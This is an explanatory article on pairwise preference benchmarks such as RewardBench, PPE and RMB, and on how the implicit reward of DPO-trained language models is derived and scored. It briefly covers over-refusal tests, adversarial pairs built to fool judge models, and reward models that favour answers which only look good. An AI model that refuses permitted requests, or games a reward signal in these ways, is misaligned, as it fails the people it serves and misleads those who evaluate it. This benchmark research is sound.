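# Pairwise preference benchmarks for the implicit reward of trained language models

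## Preference pairs, reward models and the reward implied by a trained model

A pairwise preference benchmark is a set of prompts, each with two answers, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". A scoring system's reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the chosen answer higher. Researchers built these benchmarks to test reward models, which supply the training signal when developers adjust a language model to human preferences. The benchmarks can also test a language model that has gone through preference training, because the change in an answer's probability from before training to after can serve as its score. This score, called the implicit reward, is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability after training to its probability before, where β is a positive constant that the developer sets.

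A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call this distribution over answers a policy and write it as π(y|x). Preference training starts from a reference model, π_ref, and keeps the policy close to it. The reference model has usually already learned to follow instructions by imitating example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning.

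### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

Human labellers typically see a prompt with two answers and pick the better one. Some projects also let them declare a tie or mark how strong the preference is, and others ask them to rank four or more answers, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues describe in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (2024), the paper that introduced the benchmark RewardBench. All these judgements become preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Labels can also come from a model. In one experiment in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings of film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to rank them, which gave six pairs per opening.

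People often disagree about which answer is better. On older test sets of human judgements, Lambert and colleagues put the highest accuracy a reward model can reach at 60 to 70%, because the annotators themselves were split. A model of preferences therefore has to predict probabilities. The standard choice comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r(x,y), its reward, and turns two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the first answer:

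p(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x,y₁) / [exp r(x,y₁) + exp r(x,y₂)] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A reward that is higher by 1 gives 73%, by 2 gives 88% and by 3 gives 95%.

The preference probability depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Adding 100 points to the reward of every answer to a prompt changes no preference probability, so comparisons cannot be used to determine the absolute level of the rewards. Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent when they differ by an amount that depends only on the prompt, and their derivation relies on this equivalence.

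### Explicit reward models and reinforcement learning

An explicit reward model is a language model with an added output layer that returns a single number for a prompt and an answer. In an early version, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the added layer was a linear function of the model's final internal representation, with random starting values. Training on a pair with chosen answer y⁺ and rejected answer y⁻ minimises the loss

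−log σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻))

which is the negative log-probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the label. The difference inside the brackets is the reward margin. At a margin of zero the loss is about 0.69. It shrinks towards zero as the margin grows, and it rises roughly in proportion when the model has the pair the wrong way round.

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only has to rank answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward would serve. Correct ranking is enough for picking the best of several answers, and it is what benchmark accuracy measures. When a policy is trained against a penalty, the size of the reward also matters, because it determines how much of the penalty the reward can outweigh.

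That penalty belongs to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure for which developers first trained reward models on language. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, the policy would drift towards strange text that happens to score well. The objective therefore subtracts a charge for leaving the reference model:

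maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E stands for the average over answers that the policy generates. The KL divergence is the average, over the same answers, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities to answers and grows as those probabilities diverge. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point, where the reward model is more likely to be accurate.

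Developers have set the KL penalty very differently. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), applied it at every token to limit over-optimisation of the reward model. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) used a coefficient of 0.001 and noted that the penalty might be unnecessary. Preference training has since become one stage among several. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised September 2026) places it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

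### Deriving the implicit reward

Rafailov and colleagues showed in 2023 that the penalised objective has an exact solution, and that the solution makes a separate reward model unnecessary. Take one prompt x. Since the KL term is itself an average over the policy's answers, the whole objective fits under one average:

E[ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

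minimise E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β ]

The reward can move inside the logarithm, because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β). The expression then compares π(y|x) with π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). This second quantity is positive for every answer the reference model can produce, but it does not sum to one over all answers, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by its sum fixes that:

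Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The remaining objective is to minimise KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π_opt is the best policy. It reweights the reference model's probabilities by the exponential of the reward divided by β. Raising an answer's reward by β therefore multiplies its odds against any other answer by e, about 2.7.

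Nobody can calculate Z(x) for a real language model, since the sum runs over every possible text. Earlier researchers knew the formula for π_opt and ran into this obstacle. Rafailov and colleagues solved the formula for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log[ π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends on the prompt alone. For two answers to the same prompt it is the same number, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other:

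r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = β log[ π_opt(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x) ] − β log[ π_opt(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x) ]

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, their true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and β is 0.5. The optimal policy then assigns them probabilities of about 0.65, 0.26 and 0.09. The implicit reward is 0.59 for the first answer and −0.41 for the second. Neither matches the true reward, because both lack the term β log Z(x), which is 0.41 here. This term cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, so the difference is exactly 1, the same as between the true rewards. An implicit reward can therefore rank answers to the same prompt, but the cancellation does not justify comparing answers across prompts.

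The loss function of direct preference optimization (DPO) follows by substitution. Rafailov and colleagues took the loss for an explicit reward model and wrote the log ratio wherever the reward had stood:

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ] )

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on preference pairs. The policy does not have to generate answers during training, and the developer does not need a second network for the reward. Each step raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of σ(implicit reward of y⁻ − implicit reward of y⁺). The weight is largest for pairs that the implicit reward currently orders wrongly. A simpler method that left out this weight produced summaries consisting of the word "when" repeated over and over.

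Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, point out that explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same language model and learn from the same pairs with the same loss. They differ only in how they compute the reward. An explicit model applies a linear layer to the language model's internal representation, while an implicit one uses the probabilities of the answer's tokens. As the paper's title suggests, this difference is enough to make implicit reward models perform worse on many tests.

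### What the derivation assumes

Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the log-ratio form can represent every class of equivalent reward functions, provided the reference model gives every answer a probability above zero. Each class contains exactly one member that some policy expresses as a log ratio. A suitable policy therefore exists, but whether training finds it depends on conditions that real training meets only in part.

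One condition is that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. A single score per answer cannot represent a cycle, in which labellers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Cycles can arise even when every labeller is consistent. If one person ranks the answers A, B, C, another B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C and two prefer C to A. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) says that when labellers have different tastes, pairwise data cannot show what those tastes are, because that takes rankings of three or more answers. Developers normally fit the model to whatever pairs they have, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) examines when such data fit any Bradley-Terry score. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the effect of a failed assumption on DPO as less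 studied. Explicit reward models trained with the same loss share the weakness, so it cannot explain why they perform differently from implicit rewards.

The derivation also assumes that training can reach the optimal policy. It lets the policy assign any probabilities to answers, but a real network has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing one answer's probability changes others. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, proved that DPO then finds the closest reward to the true one that the network can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair of answers occurs in the data. In an example they constructed, three answers have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference model gives them equal probability. The policy has one parameter, which raises the first answer's probability and lowers the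 second's, or the reverse. Most of the training pairs compare the first answer with the third, so training raises the first answer's probability to fit them, which makes the second answer, the best of the three, the least likely. This happens even with unlimited labels whose only errors come from the randomness of the Bradley-Terry model. A policy with one parameter is far simpler than a network with billions, and the analysis holds for large β, where the policy stays near the reference model. But the example shows that more data of the same kind may not correct a wrong ranking.

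A further condition is coverage, which means that the training data must contain information about all the answers that matter. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) again uses an example with three answers, of which the reference model only ever produces two. A policy can have implicit rewards for those two that are almost exactly right but each slightly too low. Its probabilities for them then add up to slightly less than one, and the remainder goes to the third answer, although the training pairs contain no information about it. Because the reference model gives that answer a probability of zero, the KL penalty is infinite, and the policy scores as badly as possible on the original objective.

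Real language models give every text a probability above zero, so the infinity does not occur. But the guarantee that Song and colleagues prove for DPO weakens as the largest possible ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's grows, and that ratio can be enormous for long texts. RLHF needs a weaker condition because it samples from the policy during training and penalizes drift from the reference model on those samples. Song and colleagues also note that the usual claim that DPO and RLHF are equivalent requires the implicit reward to be correct for every answer. Learning from examples can at best guarantee accuracy on average, over answers like those in the training data.

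Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, add a requirement on the reference model. If the reference model favours the rejected answer strongly enough, even the optimal policy still gives that answer the higher probability, and they conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue different goals in such cases. Their equations show that the difference in implicit reward still equals the difference in true reward in these cases. The objection therefore doesn't change the ranking by implicit reward, but it does apply to what the policy writes.

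None of these results measures how often a trained model misranks answers in practice. The 2023 experiments don't either, because they judged text that the models generated. On summaries of Reddit posts, for instance, GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's version to a human-written one in about 61% of cases, against 57% for PPO. Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO compares with learning from an explicit reward model on unfamiliar kinds of input. A benchmark of preference pairs measures misranking directly. Misranking matters in practice because a model's implicit reward can be used to train it further. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the implicit reward to label a model's own new answers for another round of training, so any ranking errors would pass into the next model. They called the implicit reward an imperfect proxy for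 human preferences and mixed the original human data back in.

### Log ratios from any two models

The formula also applies to policies that DPO did not produce. For any two language models π and π_ref that share a vocabulary, we can define a reward as β times the log ratio of π's probability to π_ref's. Substituting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives back π, with Z(x) equal to one. In this sense, every model is the optimal result of RLHF for some reward, relative to any starting model that gives all answers a positive probability. Researchers can therefore run a preference benchmark on models trained by other methods, or on models whose training they know little about. The choice of β does not affect the benchmark result, because multiplying by a positive factor does not change which of two answers has the higher reward.

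Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Dr. SoW*, tested how well such improvised rewards work. They scored 221 pairs of models from the Llama and Mistral families on RewardBench. The models included base models with no instruction training and models tuned with several alternatives to DPO. Accuracy rose with the gap between the two models on ArenaHard, a test of chat quality. When the gap was near zero, accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. Almost any preference-tuned model gave a useful signal when the comparison model was a base model or one with supervised fine-tuning only.

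In their experiments with repeated rounds of DPO, computing the ratio against the base model gave clearly better scores than computing it against the previous round's model. This result was less expected, because each round had used the previous round's model as its reference, so in theory that model is the right choice for the ratio. The ratio to the base model reflects all the training since the base model, from instruction tuning to earlier rounds of preference training, and this evidently matches the benchmark's labels better than the last round alone.

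Computing the log ratio from an arbitrary pair of models makes the score more useful for labelling data but harder to interpret. With a DPO policy and its true reference model, training fitted the log ratio to the preference pairs, so a low score means that the fit did not carry over to the benchmark. With an arbitrary pair, the ratio was never fitted to anything. A low score may mean that the policy learned poor preferences, or that the comparison model had already learned the same preferences as the policy. A high score may come more from supervised fine-tuning than from preference data.

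More is lost when no reference model is available. *Reward Auditor* (2025), a method for testing reward models under realistic disturbances, handles this case by setting π_ref(y|x) to 1, which leaves only the policy's probability. This ranks answers by how likely the policy is to write them, so the effect of preference training can no longer be separated from tendencies the model already had. The ranking also tends to favour short answers, because each additional token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one.

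## How one pair is scored

To score a preference pair with an implicit reward, an evaluator needs the prompt, the two answers, the policy and the reference model. Both models process the finished answers without generating any text and return a probability for every token, so each pair takes four runs, one for each answer under each model.

### From text to reward accuracy

Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends. The evaluator first puts the prompt x and the answer y into the same format, called the chat template, and splits the text into tokens. The policy then assigns each answer token a probability given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is log π(y|x). The same sum under the reference model is log π_ref(y|x), and subtracting it from the policy's sum gives the log ratio.

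Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, a benchmark of preferences for different writing styles, wrote the score as a single sum over the answer's tokens t₁, t₂ and so on:

score(x,y) = Σ_i [ log π(t_i | x, t₁…t_(i−1)) − log π_ref(t_i | x, t₁…t_(i−1)) ]

Multiplying this by β gives the implicit reward. The sum should exclude the prompt's tokens, although including them by mistake would not change the ranking, because they would add the same amount to both answers' scores. The sum should include the marker that ends the answer, since the probability of a complete answer includes the probability of stopping there.

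The evaluator records a win if the chosen answer has the higher score, and the share of wins is the reward accuracy. A score unrelated to the labels would win half the time, so chance is 50%. In one RewardBench subset of 92 pairs, Tülu 2 DPO 13B ranked only 25% correctly. Guessing would almost never do that badly, so the model's implicit reward systematically favoured the answers labelled rejected on these pairs.

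Using two models takes more memory than using one explicit reward model. Lambert and colleagues note that an evaluator can avoid this by running the policy and the reference model one after the other. The reference model normally stays fixed, so the evaluator can also compute its sums once in advance. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for an open-source training tool, lists this as an option.

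### A worked example

Suppose the two models give a pair of answers these log-probabilities:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under the policy | −120 | −95 |
| Log-probability under the reference model | −126 | −98 |
| Log ratio | 6 | 3 |
| Implicit reward with β = 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The chosen answer has the higher log ratio, so the pair counts as correct. But the rejected answer is still e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times more likely than the chosen one under the policy. Under the reference model, it was e²⁸ (about 1.4 trillion) times more likely. Training has cut the rejected answer's advantage by a factor of e³, about 20, and the implicit reward measures only this change. Likelihood ranking accuracy, which compares the policy's probabilities directly, would count the same pair as wrong.

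Training made both answers more likely in this example, but a pair can count as correct even when training makes both less likely. Log ratios of −3 and −6 would give the same margin.

With β = 0.1 the reward margin is 0.3, which the Bradley-Terry model converts to a preference probability of σ(0.3), about 57%. With β = 0.5 the margin would be 1.5 and the probability about 82%. Changing β doesn't change which answer ranks higher, but it does affect any measure that uses the size of the margin. *Reward Auditor*, for example, treats the preference probability as the model's confidence and measures how far it drops when a prompt has typing errors or an answer changes format. Such a test can detect a shrinking margin before the model ranks the pair incorrectly. For implicit rewards, though, part of the difference between two models' results may come from their values of β.

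### Finding the right reference model

Hugging Face's trainer uses the model that DPO started from as the reference by default, but developers can supply another, so someone testing a published model has to find out which one was used. In the Allen Institute for AI's *RewardBench*, the evaluator names the reference model in the command that starts the test. One sample command in the benchmark's code repository pairs the chat model StableLM Zephyr 3B with StableLM 3B 4E1T, a pretrained model from the same family.

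Developers don't always disclose which reference model they used. Lambert and colleagues found DPO models whose documentation didn't specify whether the reference was only pretrained or had also been through supervised fine-tuning. For Mixtral 8x7B Instruct and the Qwen chat models, the developers disclosed little beyond their use of DPO. These models still scored well on RewardBench, so uncertainty about the reference doesn't necessarily ruin the result.

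When Lambert and colleagues replaced the reference model with a similar but different base model, the accuracy of DPO models fell to about the level of guessing. A likely reason is that the log ratio then includes every difference between two separately trained models, as well as the effect of preference training. Suppose the log-probabilities they give to a 150-token answer differ by an average of 0.05 per token. This adds 7.5 to the log ratio, more than twice the gap of 3 in the worked example, and may be unrelated to the quality of the answer.

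The finding does not rule out every substitute, since Xu and colleagues got useful rankings from many improvised pairs of models. But a score near 50% can come from a mismatched reference as easily as from poor preferences, and accuracy alone does not show which. Hugging Face's trainer also lets developers update the reference model during training, in which case no single model is the right reference for the whole run.

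### Unequal lengths

The log ratio is a sum over tokens, so longer answers contribute more terms. Because these terms can be positive or negative, a long answer doesn't automatically get a lower score, as it tends to when an evaluator uses the policy's probability without a reference model. But small changes in the same direction can still add up. In the worked example, suppose the chosen answer has 150 tokens and the rejected one has 60. The average change per token is then 0.04 for the chosen answer and 0.05 for the rejected one, so comparing averages would reverse the result and count the pair as wrong.

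Hugging Face's trainer offers a version of the DPO loss that averages over tokens instead of summing, to reduce length bias. The average is the natural score for a model trained with this version. The ordinary loss fits the sum to the preference pairs, so averaging would test a different reward from the one the model was trained on. Accuracies computed with sums and with averages are therefore not directly comparable.

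The differences in length can be large. In RMGAP, answers written to be as terse as possible average 528 tokens, and those written to be as verbose as possible average 1,117. Lambert and colleagues tried to limit the problem in RewardBench by making chosen answers about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter. This keeps a preference for long answers from raising the score, but it could reward a preference for short ones.

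### Ties, templates and numerical noise

Benchmarks differ in how they treat equal scores. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a win. RewardBench and RMGAP require the chosen answer to score strictly higher, so a tie counts as a loss. The choice matters most when the policy and the reference model are identical, because every log ratio is then zero and every pair is a tie. Accuracy is 50% under the first rule and 0% under the second.

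Rounding can also produce ties. Many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that represents values between 64 and 128 only in steps of 0.5. If the software stores the summed log-probabilities in this format, rounding can erase or reverse a small margin. Summing the log-probabilities at higher precision avoids the problem.

Other errors come from the way software prepares the text. *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an article in Interconnects, the newsletter of the benchmark's lead author, investigates several of them in explicit reward models. A user had reported that one model's accuracy on the same data was 42.9%, 47.6% or 48.0%, depending on whether the software processed one, two or three examples at a time. For another model, the software had cut off the ends of long answers, including the end marker from which the model computes its reward.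 DeBERTa, an older type of model, gave scores from −1.98 to −2.74 to five identical copies of a text.

The model in the user's report was also run with the wrong chat template. Across several batch sizes (the number of examples processed together), its accuracy was 46.5% to 47.9% with the wrong template and 45.2% to 46.1% with the right one, so a higher score does not prove that the set-up is correct. Even a well-implemented model went from 76.4% to 77.6% on 985 prompts when the batch size rose from 1 to 20, a net change of 11 pairs. Interconnects concludes that errors of 1 to 3% are unavoidable for most accuracy results, and that models with small margins are the most sensitive.

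Implicit rewards may be at least as sensitive to numerical noise as explicit ones, because their margin comes from subtracting four large sums from one another. In the worked example, numbers of around 100 leave a difference of 3. A missing end marker probably does less damage to an implicit reward, because it removes only one term from the sum, whereas an explicit model computes its whole reward at that position.

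### Combining subsets into one score

Most benchmarks contain several kinds of pairs and report one overall number. RewardBench computes an accuracy for each of five sections, then takes a weighted average. The last column shows the results for Tülu 2 DPO 13B.

| Section | Pairs | How the subsets count | Weight in the overall score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | by number of pairs | 2/9 | 95.8% |
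| Chat Hard | 456 | by number of pairs | 2/9 | 58.3% |
| Safety | 740 | by number of pairs | 2/9 | 78.2% |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | mathematics and code equally | 2/9 | 73.2% |
| Prior Sets | about 17,200 | four older test sets equally | 1/9 | 49.5% |
| Overall | | | | 73.4% |

AI2 explains in the repository that weighting by the number of pairs prevents small subsets from having too much influence. In Chat Hard, the model ranked 266 of 456 pairs correctly, or 58.3%. A plain average of the section's six subsets would give 56.8%. Reasoning has 447 mathematics pairs and 984 code pairs but weights the two subjects equally, so each mathematics pair counts 2.2 times as much as a code pair.

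Lambert and colleagues halved the weight of Prior Sets because they considered its data noisy and its tasks poorly defined. This model does no better than chance on Prior Sets, so the weight affects its overall score. The score would be 71.0% with Prior Sets at full weight and 76.4% without it, even though no pair's result would change. Overall scores are comparable only if they use the same sections and weights.

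*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) takes an unweighted average of the scores from six domains. One domain has 102 prompts and another 495, so a prompt in the smaller one counts almost five times as much. In most domains, each prompt comes with one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the model must give the correct answer the highest score. Random guessing scores 25%, so percentages from the two benchmarks are not on the same scale. The Ties domain has prompts with several correct answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. Its score depends partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. β multiplies both quantities, so it does not affect this comparison either.

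### Sampling error

A subset is a sample of the pairs that its makers could have included, and another sample would give a somewhat different accuracy. If the pairs are independent, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The smallest subset in Chat Hard has 37 pairs. At an accuracy of 70%, its standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 37), or about 7.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 85%. Tülu 2 DPO 13B got 26 of the 37 pairs right (70.3%), and the explicit reward model UltraRM 13B got 32 right (86.5%). The 16-point gap between them is a difference of six pairs.

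Since both models scored the same pairs, it is better to compare them only on the pairs where they disagree. Suppose UltraRM was right and Tülu wrong on six pairs, and the reverse never happened. If neither model were really better, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If UltraRM had instead won ten of the disagreements and lost four, both models' accuracies would be the same as before, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time. Lambert and colleagues released the scores of individual answers, so readers can check the actual split. *Reward Auditor* also uses paired data. It compares a model's confidence on each pair before and after a disturbance, then tests whether the average drop is larger than chance would explain.

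Larger sections give more precise results. For Tülu 2 DPO 13B, the standard error is about 2.3 points in Chat Hard and about 0.7 points for the overall score. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat greater, because the pairs are not fully independent. The code pairs cover the same 164 programming problems in six languages. In the paper's table of the 20 best open models, three DPO models share an overall score of 73.4% and a fourth, SOLAR 10.7B, has 74.0%. This 0.6-point gap is too small to establish whether SOLAR is better than the other three. Sampling error is in addition to the numerical noise, and it does not include mistakes such as using the wrong reference model, which scoring more pairs would not correct.

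### Reward accuracy during training

Developers often see reward accuracy during training, long before anyone runs a benchmark. DPO uses the four log-probabilities of each pair to compute its loss, so training software can report accuracy with almost no extra computation. Hugging Face's trainer logs the average implicit rewards of chosen and rejected answers, the average margin and the share of pairs ranked correctly. A DPO guide from the AI company Thinking Machines describes the same four measures.

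The scale of these numbers can vary even within one log. In a sample log from Thinking Machines, the average reward is 0.0536 for chosen answers and 0.0322 for rejected ones, a difference of about 0.0215. The logged margin is 0.0021, about a tenth of that. An extra factor of β = 0.1 would explain the discrepancy. Such a factor doesn't affect accuracy, so accuracy is easier to compare across training programs than the margin is.

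At the start of DPO, the policy is normally identical to the reference model, so every pair is a tie. A program that counts only strict wins should then report an accuracy of zero, apart from numerical noise. After the first few updates, the log ratios differ from zero and accuracy starts to reflect what the policy has learned.

During the first pass through the data, accuracy on training pairs is close to accuracy on unseen pairs, because the software computes each pair's log-probabilities before the policy learns from that pair. The exception is when several pairs share a prompt or an answer. From the second pass on, the policy has already trained on every pair it is scored on. Accuracy can then rise because the policy has memorised individual labels, including those that other annotators would dispute. Lambert and colleagues note that developers usually run DPO for more than one pass.

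Developers can guard against this by measuring accuracy separately on held-back pairs, which Hugging Face's trainer supports. The drop in accuracy on these pairs depends on how closely they resemble the training data. In one experiment, Razin and colleagues trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. The implicit reward models reached 100% accuracy on the training pairs and 99.3% on new ones. The small gap is unsurprising because both sets came from the same procedure and had unambiguous labels.

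Pairs held back from an ordinary preference dataset have the same prompt sources, answer sources and labelling method as the training pairs. A benchmark such as RewardBench usually differs from the training data in all of these respects. A model's accuracy on the benchmark therefore reflects distribution shift as well as memorisation, and a model can do well on the held-back pairs and poorly on the benchmark even when the software computes every score correctly.

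## How the pairs are made and what makes one answer correct

Reward accuracy measures agreement with a benchmark's labels, so its meaning depends on how the makers decided which answer was better. Some labels record one person's taste, and others record whether a program passed its tests. The makers also choose where the rejected answers come from, which affects how hard the errors are to notice and whether a model can pick out those answers by something irrelevant, such as their length.

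### Ways of ordering two answers

The most direct method is to ask people. On the public website Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous language models and votes for one. The vote reflects everything the user cared about, including tone and layout, and another user might have voted the other way.

One way to make pairs with less work is to take the chosen answer from a strong model and the rejected one from a weak model. In one RewardBench subset, the chosen answers come from GPT-4 Turbo and the rejected ones from Alpaca 7B. Their win rates on the chat test AlpacaEval were 97.7% and 26.5%. Strong models still make mistakes, so Lambert and colleagues read the pairs and removed those in which the chosen answer was incorrect or ignored clear formatting instructions.

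Researchers can also plant an error in an answer. For part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues instructed models to put subtle factual mistakes in their answers, then paired these with accurate answers to the same prompts.

In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer by comparing it with a known solution or by running tests. Software can also check whether a reply follows some kinds of instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u".

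In safety pairs for prompts designed to elicit dangerous or offensive text, the correct answer is a refusal and the wrong one is a harmful reply. Lambert and colleagues took the refusals from GPT-3.5 and the harmful replies from Dolphin, an uncensored version of Mistral 7B. For harmless prompts that contain alarming words, they marked the refusal as wrong. These labels depend on a policy about what a model should refuse, which people can reasonably disagree about.

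### What RewardBench contains

RewardBench has 2,985 pairs in its four main sections, mostly adapted from existing tests, plus about 17,000 pairs from older preference datasets.

| Section | Source of the pairs | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | AlpacaEval: strong models against weak ones | 290 |
| | MT Bench: answers that GPT-4 rated 9 or 10 against answers it rated 1 to 5 | 68 |
| Chat Hard | MT Bench: answers rated 7 or 8 against answers rated 5 or 6 | 37 |
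| | LLMBar: ordinary comparisons | 100 |
| | LLMBar: adversarial comparisons | 319 |
| Safety | Refusals against dangerous or offensive replies | 200 |
| | XSTest: prompts that a model should refuse | 154 |
| | XSTest: prompts that a model should answer | 250 |
| | Do-Not-Answer: harmless against harmful replies | 136 |
| Reasoning | PRM800K: reference solutions against a model's wrong ones | 447 |
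| | HumanEvalPack: working against buggy code in six languages | 984 |
| Prior Sets | Anthropic's helpfulness test set | 6,192 |
| | Anthropic's helpful, honest and harmless set | 221 |
| | Stanford Human Preferences | 1,741 |
| | OpenAI's summary comparisons | 9,000 |

The adversarial pairs come from LLMBar, a test designed to fool language models acting as judges. In most of them, the rejected answer responds well to a slightly different question. If the prompt asks how to store tomatoes, the rejected answer might be fluent advice on growing them. In 134 pairs that question comes from elsewhere in the dataset, and in another 92 GPT-4 wrote it. For 47 pairs GPT-4 wrote a deliberately unhelpful reply to the original prompt, and the last 46 are hand-made trick pairs. The explicit reward model Starling-RM-34B ranked 91% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs correctly, but only 31% of the 134 adversarial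 pairs that use another question from the dataset. It evidently gave more weight to how good an answer looked than to whether it fitted the prompt.

In many of the code pairs, the working and buggy programs differ by only one or two tokens, such as "<" in place of "<=", so length and style don't help identify the working one. Tokens before the first difference add the same amount to both programs' implicit reward scores. The result therefore depends only on the changed tokens and on how the change affects the probability of the code that follows.

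A safety benchmark needs both dangerous prompts and prompts that deserve an answer, because otherwise a model could score perfectly by favouring every refusal. The explicit reward model UltraRM 13B got 95% of the XSTest pairs right when the prompt deserved an answer, but only 18% when the prompt was dangerous. The cautious answer is still correct in 490 of the 740 pairs, so a scorer that always preferred it would reach 66%. Lambert and colleagues left out 46 XSTest prompts because none of their models would comply and asking people to write toxic replies was not feasible.

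People checked the pairs by hand and were told not to skip a pair merely because the choice was hard. They discarded about 10% of the MT Bench answers, but some errors survived. Lambert and colleagues print an example of a pair that was kept, in which the prompt asks how often "Amazon", "river" and "you" occur in a paragraph. "Amazon" occurs seven times, but the chosen answer gives two and the rejected answer gives one, so a model has to score one wrong count above another. In the hardest MT Bench subset, most pairs differ in style, and the checkers accepted the existing order if they could find some reason for it.

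### Preference Proxy Evaluations and RMB

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, objected to two features of this kind of benchmark. Labels from a language model can carry that model's biases, even when humans check them. Planted errors may also differ from the errors models make on their own, which are the ones a reward model scores during training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), therefore uses only human votes and automatic checks.

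The human half has 16,038 pairs from Chatbot Arena. Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 votes so that 20 strong models appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, then sampled the final set from the rest. The votes come from 6,120 people, and the prompts are in more than 121 languages, although over half are in English. All 20 models had already had some form of preference training, so neither answer is likely to be obviously bad. The accuracy calculation excludes votes for a tie.

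The other half has 2,555 prompts from five tests with checkable answers, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, programming and precise instructions. One of four models answered each prompt 32 times, giving 81,760 answers in total. Because a reward model compares only answers from the same model, it cannot succeed by recognising which model is stronger. Frick and colleagues discarded prompts that the answering model always got right or always got wrong, and most of those where fewer than 10% or more than 90% of its answers were correct. Very rare correct answers are often lucky guesses with nonsensical reasoning. Five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, provide an accuracy score. The full set of 32 shows whether a reward model still picks a correct answer as the number of candidates grows, or more often picks a wrong one that happens to score well.

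Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) were more concerned about narrow coverage in *RMB*. People want a summary to be concise but may want a story to be long, so a reward model that works in one setting can fail in another. RMB has more than 18,000 pairs in 49 scenarios, 37 for helpfulness and 12 for harmlessness. Its roughly 3,200 prompts come mainly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations, and 14 language models of varied strength wrote the answers. GPT-4 Turbo listed five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then rated every answer on a five-point scale. Zhou and colleagues paired answers whose ratings differed, but by less than 2.5 points, to exclude the easiest comparisons.

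Some of RMB's safety pairs set a refusal against compliance, while others contain two harmless replies, one of which is better. If a user mentions self-harm, for example, a bare refusal may be safe but still worse than a reply that offers support. The benchmark also has lists with one winner and at least two losers, and a reward model gets a list right only if it ranks the winner above every loser. GPT-4o, acting as the reward model, was right on 81.5% of the helpfulness pairs but only 63.9% of the helpfulness lists.

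### RewardBench 2

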